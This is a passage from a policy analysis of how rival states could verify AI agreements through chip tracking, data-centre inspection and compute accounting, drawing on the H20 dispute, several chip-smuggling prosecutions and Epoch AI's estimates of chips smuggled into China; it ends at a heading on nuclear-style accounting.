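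On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and supply evidence. Its statement cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features, and unnamed American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature, but it identified no specific flaw.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", CTV News reported. Companies had reason to take the summons seriously, even though it was not a penalty. In 2023 the same regulator failed the American memory maker Micron in a security review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

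By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the chip "not safe" and outdated, International Business Times UK's *Inside Nvidia–China Fallout* reports. On 21 August, Huang was still denying that the chip was unsafe.

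The sceptical argument from this episode is that governments judge a monitoring device partly by what its sponsors want it for. Washington proposed location checks to keep chips away from China, so if diplomats later offer the same checks to verify a treaty, Beijing will have reason to regard them as espionage. The last step is an inference, since the regulator was discussing a commercial product and not an arms control agreement.

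Beijing may also have had commercial motives. Fortune (2025) observed that Beijing would be happy for Chinese companies to buy local alternatives. According to Geopolitechs, scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two members of Trump's cabinet publicly said that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth. If Beijing did have commercial motives, the security complaint may have been partly a pretext, which would make it weaker evidence of how China would receive a treaty.

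Whatever the motive, the episode fits poorly with Huang's view that denying China chips drives its self-sufficiency. Washington relaxed a control, and within weeks Beijing was steering buyers away from the American chip. This is only one case, and the chip was weak, but it suggests that renewed sales alone would not restore China's dependence and that Beijing may value an offer of chips less than American negotiators would hope.

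Supporters of verification have a good answer to the charge of espionage, which is to make the monitoring mutual. Under the tracking that worried Chinese regulators, American devices in China would have reported to Americans. A treaty could also place similar devices in American data centres, reporting to Chinese inspectors, and let both sides examine the published designs, as Shavit recommends. If Beijing accepted devices that its own engineers had helped to build, that would suggest the H20 dispute was about who controls the equipment. If it refused even those, the obstacle would be inspection itself, which no change to the chips would remove.

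## The case that verification depends on consent more than on concentration

The H20 dispute did not settle whether Beijing objects to American monitoring or to any inspection. For those who think consent matters most, whether verification can work depends on the answer. If the United States and China both admit inspectors, each can check the other's data centres, regardless of where the chips were made. If either refuses, control of supply is a poor substitute, because a supplier can stop selling chips but cannot see how buyers use the chips they already have.

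Two long studies from July 2025 supply most of the evidence for this view, although neither argues for it by name. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, describes six ways for rival states to check how large data centres use their chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examines which kinds of AI agreements states could verify, and how soon. These researchers are not a separate camp, since Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, also co-wrote the second study.

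Harack and colleagues explain that watching from outside is not enough. Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are running a chatbot or a forbidden training run. Spies sometimes learn more, but a government that learned of a violation this way might keep quiet to protect its source.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues break verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no hidden data centres exist. A gap in any one check is enough to allow cheating, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. The plan covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months, not smaller ones.

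A layer, in their scheme, is a set of similar methods that could complete all four checks without the other layers.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspected state must allow | Readiness in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data and models that the chip runs | Chips with trusted features that stay switched on, and disclosure of their design | Some features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
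| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices on its network links, and keys to any encrypted traffic | Nobody has solved the analysis; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, plus reruns of declared work | Power draw, temperature and similar signals; samples of past work | Sensors in its data centres, and its code, data and models for testing in a secure cluster | Sensors can be simple; tests for faked records are incomplete |
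| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Regular private meetings between staff and inspectors | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | What staff give away under questioning | Access to staff on agreed topics | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever agents, intercepts and hacking reach | Nothing | In use already, with uncertain reach |

Only national intelligence works without the inspected state's cooperation.

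Features inside the chip would give the clearest view. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps secret from the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

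But inspectors would rely on chips that the other side might have designed, and that their makers built for speed more than security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high security rating. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times that many frontier chips.

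Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices. They would record a random sample of a cluster's traffic, and inspectors would compare it with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Taps between chips would capture the most, but those links carry terabytes a second through proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry about a tenth as much, still enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps there would also miss any traffic between chips in the same server.

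Harack and colleagues point out that external devices also suit rivals better. Most of these devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in an older factory. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs for taps and sensors, and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. This would partly address the Chinese complaint about back doors, and it would work even if neither side could buy from TSMC.

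The staff-based layers exploit the size of AI projects. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 of its own contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Under the whistleblower scheme, the inspected state would regularly send all relevant employees to a building that the inspectors secure. There, each employee could check the official declarations about their own work and report anything false. Because they would all go, a visit would not identify anyone as an informer.

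A determined government could assign a violation to a small, loyal team, and automation is reducing the number of people a project needs. The two studies disagree about how much this matters. Baker and colleagues include staff-based methods among their six layers of verification, while Harack and colleagues think these methods are too unreliable to be the only way of verifying an important agreement. Harack and colleagues seem right about a treaty between the United States and China, because either government could control which staff the inspectors met.

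Using several layers makes sense because they fail in different ways. A hacked chip can issue a false certificate, but it still draws power, so power monitoring could detect its use. Defeating the technical layers also takes accomplices, any of whom might talk. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that any change to an existing chip's design normally goes through several rounds of approval, so many people in the company would know about it.

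### Rerunning declared work

Shavit's proposal relied on snapshots that the chips saved. Inspectors can run a similar test without trusting the chips by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training.

The operator would load its checkpoints, code and training data into a secure cluster. Inspectors would supply and run the machines, while the inspected state controlled everything that left the building. Inspectors would pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the declaration is true, the result should be very close to the later checkpoint. Inspectors cannot demand an exact match because many AI chips introduce slight random differences, but in some experiments these were small compared with the signs of cheating. For a finished model, inspectors would regenerate a sample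 of its answers to users.

A cheat could join records from two different training runs, or write code that copies in the expected result instead of computing it. Requiring a random starting point and a random order of data makes many fakes much harder to produce. But developers cannot fix the order in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues propose further checks for such cases but acknowledge that someone may invent an attack that evades every check.

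### Accounting for chip-hours

Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared work took place. To find out whether the same chips also did something else, inspectors would compare the total time the chips were running with the time the declared work needed. This is compute accounting, and one version uses the formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

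Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a piece of work achieves.

Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days. Electricity meters show every chip working throughout, for a total of 24 million chip-hours. The operator declares one training run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors confirm it by rerunning samples. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second, or about 3.56 × 10^18 an hour. Inspectors assume 50 per cent utilisation, which large training runs commonly reach, so each chip-hour accounts for 1.78 × 10^18 operations.

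The declared run then accounts for about 19 million chip-hours and leaves almost 5 million unexplained. At the same utilisation, the unexplained hours would be enough for a secret run of nearly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost nine times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

The operator could still be innocent. If its software achieved only 40 per cent utilisation, the declared run would have taken all 24 million hours. Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware, and inspectors cannot determine it from a power meter. Baker and colleagues would assume a high figure, because a low one would let a cheating operator pass off hidden work as inefficiency. A high figure produces false alarms, which inspectors could reduce by helping operators make their software more efficient or by checking whether power use over time fits the declared work.

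The example also shows that the method can miss small violations. A run of exactly 10^24 FLOP would take only about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.3 per cent of the total, and an error of one and a half percentage points in the utilisation estimate would hide it. A secret project using 2,000 chips for two months would take 12 per cent of the total and be much easier to notice. Compute accounting is therefore better suited to detecting the large projects that Baker and colleagues had in mind than to enforcing the MIRI threshold. They expect it to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of undeclared compute dangerous.

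### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues start from the agreement states want to make. They consider five kinds of agreement: sharing knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, pooling resources in a joint project, preparing for AI emergencies, and regulating how states develop and use AI.

They also deliberately choose difficult assumptions. The first is that developers can split training among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites too. They also assume that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover in detail. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

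Harack and colleagues' main finding is that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. States can already verify that a joint project uses pooled resources properly, and they can verify transfers of knowledge or chips if the sender accepts some risk of misuse. They cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues think five years of serious effort would make this possible.

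Another finding is that verification will probably remain infeasible for some activities. The clearest case is detailed regulation of AI-enabled weapons, because the weapons move around and armed forces want to hide how they work. The third main finding is that research and policy work now can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to the parties' security.

For data centres, they propose that the operator produce cryptographic commitments as the work proceeds. These are short codes that tie the operator to specific data without revealing it. The operator would later submit the data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Software there would confirm that the data matched the codes, test it against the rules, and release only the results. Either the chips' own confidential computing or new network hardware could generate the codes, and using both would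 protect the scheme if one had a flaw.

Their pessimistic assumptions do not include a secret chip factory or a major power that refuses to take part. The case that verification depends more on consent rests entirely on the possibility of such a refusal, while a secret factory would again raise the question of how concentrated the chip supply is.

### Where concentration comes back

All these methods begin with data centres that inspectors know about. To rule out hidden ones, Baker and colleagues propose following a sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, or building chips and servers that cannot run forbidden work. Neither method covers chips from an undeclared factory. Baker and colleagues accept that someone would have to find the chip factories before restrictions built into chips could help.

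The six layers are less independent than they look, because a secret chip factory would keep all three technical layers from detecting hidden data centres, leaving only staff and spies to reveal the factory. Since a regime is only as strong as its weakest check, this shared weakness matters more than any flaw in a power sensor.

Harack and colleagues concede that secret production would make any accounting based on known chips misleading. But they argue that money and skilled people committed to declared factories cannot also go to secret ones, so outsiders could at least estimate how large the secret output might be. Like Shavit, they suggest tracking lithography machines to locate factories. They leave the details of supply-chain monitoring to other researchers.

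Neither study fully solves the problem of chips already in circulation. Baker and colleagues call these chips a challenge and hope inspectors could confirm where many of them are and who owns them.

The argument therefore depends on an unstated premise that advanced chip plants are rare and conspicuous enough for inspectors to notice a secret one. It does not require anyone to control the chip supply.

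Control of supply still matters for countries that stay outside an agreement. Baker and colleagues, like Belfield, suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers might still smuggle chips or rent data centres in other jurisdictions. Verification between the two leading powers therefore depends mostly on their consent, while concentration limits how many other governments need to consent.

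### Remote consent and unfinished devices

One objection is that no major power is close to granting this much access. Inspectors would test a rival's most valuable models, attach devices to its computers and talk privately to its staff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects resistance from governments that see such checks as a security risk or as interference in domestic affairs. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.

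They reply that better tools can make consent easier to give. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because they first had to work out how to verify it. A government gives up much less by allowing a test of a secret model if the test reveals only whether the model passed. Baker and colleagues add that danger can change minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. These are good reasons to think today's refusals may not be permanent, but they don't show that either government wants a limit on AI, and a state that doesn't want one has no use for an easier way to verify it.

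The devices are far from ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For the most precise results, states might need a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Funding has been small. Donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices and expected to add $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range.

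Estimates of the time needed vary widely. Harack and colleagues think focused teams might design, build and deploy external devices in as little as several months, but they say the difficulty, cost and timing of their own network-based scheme remain uncertain. New features inside chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's stock. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility". Baker, Harack and Scher all joined the round table that informed the board's brief, so this range is not an independent check on their optimism, but it does show that informed people still disagree about whether the hardware can work at all.

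If the optimists' estimate of tens of millions of dollars is right, money is not the obstacle, since that is less than a thousandth of what four chip designers spent on components in 2025. Time could be a bigger problem, because a crisis might lead to consent to verification before the devices exist. Inspectors would then have to begin with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence reports.

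## What smuggling cases show about how many chips escape

Since 2022, the United States has also relied on sales records, site visits and informants to keep its best AI chips out of China. US prosecutors have described in detail how those methods fail. Their cases are the best evidence so far of how well anyone can track a chip after it leaves the factory.

### Where suppliers lose sight of a chip

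A server maker that uses Nvidia's chips may sell its machines to a distributor, which sells them to a cloud company, which installs them in a rented building. Each firm has an invoice for its own sale but relies on its customer to learn about the next one. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

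Chips are easiest to track between the chip designer and the server maker, because both are large companies whose records should match. They are hardest to track at the data centre. Huang said that servers often sit there in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. A boxed server draws no power and can't respond to a location check, so an inspector has to open the box to count it. Once the server is running, its owner may rent it to a user in China, which can be legal even where exporting the same server to China is not.

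Suppliers do have rules for tracking where their chips go. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) describes the ones for servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document who would use the servers and for what, and promise not to resell them. For any order of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and the server maker had to visit the site. As written, these rules are close to what the MIRI draft treaty would require, which is a known holder, a declared location and an inspection.

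### Five prosecutions

Most of what follows is allegation. The table gives the state of each case on 5 December 2026.

| Case | Alleged volume | What exposed it or supports the charges | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (US) | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025, at least $510 million of them diverted | Camera footage of defendants preparing fake servers; encrypted messages | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
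| Greg Lui (US) | Over $300 million of servers, 2023 to 2024 | FBI investigation; payments from shipping companies | Arrested 1 October 2026 on three counts |
| Hao Global (US) | At least $160 million of chips, exported or attempted, October 2024 to May 2025 | Federal investigation that also seized chips | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two more men charged |
| Taiwan | 130 servers, of which 74 reached China | Investigation that Supermicro says it assisted | Nine people charged in August 2026 |
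| Janford Realtor (US) | Hundreds of chips | Federal investigation | Four men charged in November 2025 |

The Janford scheme got past the most basic check, asking who the buyer is. Prosecutors say the four men bought Nvidia chips through a sham property company in Tampa, Florida, and sent them to China through Malaysia, according to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors also say the company had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A supplier might have stopped the sale by asking why a property company needed hundreds of AI processors.

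Lui owned a real computer business, EarthMade Computer, near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), accuses Lui of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, adds that the paperwork listed permitted users and destinations, and that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore. The check that failed was the end-user declaration, which the sellers filled in themselves. The payments looked stranger than the paperwork, because two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months, and shipping companies normally move other people's servers rather than buy them.

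Transit countries help smugglers because an export to them that looks legitimate may attract no official attention. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the goods left the United States labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors said that exports to either country did not require a licence at the time.

In the Hao Global case, the failed check was the description of the goods. Prosecutors allege that workers at a Houston warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the products with a made-up brand. The Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Investigators in the wider case, Operation Gatekeeper, seized more than $50 million of chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes the two men charged later as the chief executive of a Virginia IT company and the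 owner of a New York technology firm.

None of these three schemes had to get past a serious site visit, so they are less useful for judging how well inspection works than the Taiwanese and Supermicro schemes, which did.

#### Taiwan

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, say that two men at a server company called Flying Tiger got the firm onto Nvidia's whitelist and ordered 130 B300 servers. The servers were supposed to go to Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data centre operator that did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for them. The defendants allegedly knew this. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office then asked the company to approve the order and claimed that the required verification was complete. Supermicro agreed to sell.

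Of the 130 servers in the order, 50 went to China through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56, or 43 per cent. Few cases give such a precise figure, but it is weak evidence about smuggling in general, because undetected orders have an interception rate of zero and don't appear in indictments.

Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "key figure" in releasing the chips, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Nvidia said it would work with the authorities, and Supermicro credited its own cooperation for the arrests of its two former employees. Eight of the nine defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth faces charges in a related case about money taken from a distributor,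 according to the Liberty Times. Taiwanese prosecutors could bring these charges without having to prove a violation of American export law.

#### Supermicro

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* accuses a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. They allegedly sold servers to a South-East Asian firm, "Company-1", which posed as the user and passed them on to China. The scheme sped up, and in about three weeks in April and May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million went to China, a fifth of everything Company-1 bought in two years.

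Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and ordered audits as the purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had room for its servers. In August 2025 the auditors recorded 2,107 servers in storage. Prosecutors say the auditors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers were already gone.

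In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer to inspect the servers. Sun and a broker allegedly prepared the replicas again, complete with serial-number labels, while surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors have not claimed that the replicas fooled the officer, and they brought charges just three months later, so the company's audit is the clearer failure. Both inspections show that a printed serial number doesn't prove the machine under it is genuine. An inspector who opened the casing, or who switched on a few servers at random and read each chip's identity electronically, would have found the replicas at once.

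Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 and must testify if prosecutors ask, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

Company-1's identity bears on whether governments will police their own firms. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that it is a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI programme, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. Neither company is a defendant. If the sources are right, a company that helps run a government's AI policy was a main channel for smuggling, and that government would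 have been an awkward partner for inspectors.

#### A check that needs no open boxes

In both of these cases the buyer's building was too small for the order. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s need 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, the roughly 80,000 chips Company-1 bought would need 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. The 130 servers in Taiwan, with eight chips each, would need more than 1 megawatt. A grid operator could have told an inspector within a day whether either site had a large enough power connection.

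This check takes little effort, and to fake it a smuggler would have to deceive an electricity company as well as a server maker. But someone who does not profit from the sale needs to make the call. In Taiwan a salesman's side of the business vouched for the site, and at Supermicro the accused included a board member. The check also needs a limit on how long a buyer may keep chips in storage, because a buyer can otherwise keep saying that the power is coming next year.

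Every chip in these five cases left its factory legally and went missing after someone built it into a server or resold it. That fits Shavit's plan to start the register at the factory, where the count would have been right. But counting chips there would not have prevented any of the losses. For example, nobody disputed that 80,000 chips went to Company-1, which is what a factory register would have shown.

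### Megaspeed as a subtraction

The Megaspeed affair shows what happens when someone does try to balance the account. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia inspected its data centres and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes both figures from press reports and takes one from the other:

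136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 unexplained

That is 37 per cent of the imports. The gap is large enough to need an explanation even without the formal statistical method that nuclear inspectors use to decide when an inventory gap is too large to be a mistake.

The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The chips could have been in boxes, in transit, or in a building that Nvidia's staff did not visit. At eight chips per server, 50,000 chips would fill about 6,000 servers, which would fit in a few warehouses. Megaspeed could also have sold some of the chips lawfully to another company. It could settle the matter by showing inspectors the chips or the sales contracts.

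According to Huang's testimony, reported in The Korea Times, Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors examine every box, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then halted sales to it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. The Justice Department is investigating too. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that when Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion, he answered, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China."

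As of 5 December 2026, nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips. A supplier that is not allowed to inspect a box can stop selling, as Nvidia did, but it has no power to open the box or recover chips it has already sold. A treaty inspector would at least have a right of access, and a refusal would count against the state that allowed it.

The people in charge of Nvidia's own checks may not have known everything that mattered. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named general counsel Tim Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance. Teter told the committee the next day that he believed Huang had withheld information from him, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA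 General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), which is a summary by its Republican majority and not a transcript. If the summary is accurate, a regime that relies on a seller's compliance office should let that office report to inspectors without going through the chief executive.

### Estimating the chips nobody caught

Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that authorities detect, so Epoch AI built two models to estimate how much AI compute smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. One tracks chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion), and the other tracks chips on sale in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to pass through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

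#### Diversion

The diversion model starts from a list of twelve alleged cases, drawn from indictments and journalism, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then makes two adjustments. Some allegations will be wrong or exaggerated, which lowers the total, and some smuggling will have escaped notice, which raises it. In outline:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

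Epoch AI draws a value for each unknown at random from a plausible range, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the spread of the results. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents diverted, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89 per cent of the listed total. Both figures are uncertain. Prosecutors state outright only that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in Supermicro servers reached China, though they also say that most of the servers did. Epoch AI allows for anything from half to all of them. The Megaspeed figure comes from the subtraction above, and the model allows for none of those chips having gone to China. Hao Global's guilty plea, by contrast, covers 1,776 chips, less than 1 per cent of the total.

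The detection rate matters even more. Epoch AI's range for it runs from 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25. Suppose that all 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list did reach China. If investigators had detected 80 per cent of smuggling, the true total would be about 350,000. If they had detected 10 per cent, it would be 2.8 million, eight times as much, from the same evidence. (One of Epoch AI's footnotes puts the top of the range at 60 per cent, which would make the factor six.)

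The cases alone cannot establish which detection rate is right, because nobody knows how many smugglers went undetected. Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33 per cent is. It chose these over drug smuggling because a company caught once leaves records of its earlier shipments. That is a fair reason, but American investigators cannot demand accounts from a buyer in Shenzhen as tax inspectors can from a suspect, so the true rate for chips could easily be lower.

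#### Resale

The resale model uses evidence from sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The following month, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. One vendor described customers ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times later reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China between April and July 2025, and that one seller handled almost $400 million.

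Epoch AI estimates how many chips are smuggled by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then scaling up to include chips that buyers import without a vendor. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Geometric midpoints are a sensible choice when a few sellers are far larger than the rest, and here they are 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each, or about 118,000 chips in all. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through vendors, which brings the year's total to about 144,000.

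The full resale model, which covers both years, has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is this wide mainly because the highest value for sales per vendor is almost sixty times the lowest.

#### The combined figure

Epoch AI's main estimate blends the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more of China's AI compute than legal imports and domestic factories combined.

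The combined range is narrower than either model's own range, which makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Averaging two estimates reduces the error only if their errors have different causes. But five of the cases in the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale came from the Supermicro scheme.

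Measuring that overlap could help estimate how many chips are smuggled. Biologists estimate the size of a fish population by tagging some fish and checking what share of a second catch is tagged. Serial numbers could serve as the tags. If half of the smuggled chips that investigators found in China came from diversion cases they already knew about, they would have reason to think they had detected about half of the smuggling. If almost none did, the higher totals would look more likely. Nvidia and the server makers already have the serial numbers of what they sold to suspect customers, but investigators would still need a decent sample of chips inside China.

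Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is similar to two earlier ones, but their agreement should not add much confidence because two of the three build on the first. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's median. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS method.

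Part of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates arises because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, which each count as more than one H100. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025 while the compute they supplied tripled, so counting chips alone would understate the trade's growth.

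These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent outside China. In the transcript that Hendrix published, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A treaty that limited training would have to count such rentals, even where they are legal and therefore not smuggling.

### How late enforcement arrives

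Detection rates don't show when smuggling was caught, which matters because a chip stays useful for only a few years. Prosecutors indicted Lui on 29 September 2026 over shipments they date to 2023 and 2024, so any chips that reached China early in that scheme have had more than two years of use. Company-1 began buying from Supermicro in 2024, Supermicro audited it in August 2025, and the public learned of the case in March 2026. Epoch AI notes that a hold on shipments to Company-1 came long before the indictment, so other investigations may be just as far along without the public knowing.

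The Hao Global case moved faster, with guilty pleas five months after the shipments ended in May 2025. Investigators still did not stop all the chips, and 1,776 H100s apparently reached China. At 50 per cent utilisation, those chips could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 13 days.

Prosecution punishes smugglers and may deter others, but the owner of the chips can still use them after a conviction. Under an agreement to limit training, inspectors need to raise the alarm before a forbidden run finishes, and a large run lasts for months. Judging by these cases, an enforcement system that takes one to three years to bring a case would usually be too late, though a treaty body would not have to wait until it had enough evidence to convince a jury.

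### What unilateral controls can test

These cases arose under export controls, with one state trying to restrict goods that another state wants its companies to have. Chinese buyers don't have to declare their chips, Chinese police have no reason to look for sellers who are breaking no Chinese law, and American investigators lose track of the chips at the border. Chips would be smuggled under any regime with those conditions, so these cases are weak evidence of how much smuggling would occur under an agreement in which China declared its inventory and admitted inspectors.

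The difference could make cheating easier or harder to detect. If the buyer's government helped, inspectors could compare imports, electricity use and chips on site, and a company like Megaspeed could not keep its boxes shut. But if that government were cheating, inspectors would face an intelligence service instead of a few brokers with replica servers. No known smuggling case has been proven to be of that kind, although the FBI alleges that Lui's customer was the Chinese government.

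The smuggling record applies much more directly to countries that stay outside an agreement. Belfield's plan and the MIRI draft would both deny them chips through export controls enforced without the buyer's help, much like the present ones. If 3 per cent of the world's AI compute can be smuggled past the United States and its allies now, the same proportion could probably reach a determined outsider later, unless Thailand, Malaysia and other transit countries had joined the agreement and were checking their own companies.

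Smuggling would also make it harder to check the chip count that China would have to declare at the start of any treaty. Inspectors would compare the number of chips China declared on its territory with what they knew of legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. Epoch AI's range for smuggling alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, so China could leave out several hundred thousand and still be consistent with the best outside estimate. To catch the omission, inspectors would need the buyers' purchase records and electricity bills, which only China can give them.

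## Whether chips can be accounted for as nuclear material is

If China or the United States declared its chips under a treaty, the other would need a way to check the declaration. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking accounts kept by governments that might be lying. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards grew out of a political bargain, but the accounting at their core is technical, and inspectors could apply it to other goods.

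### How inspectors account for plutonium

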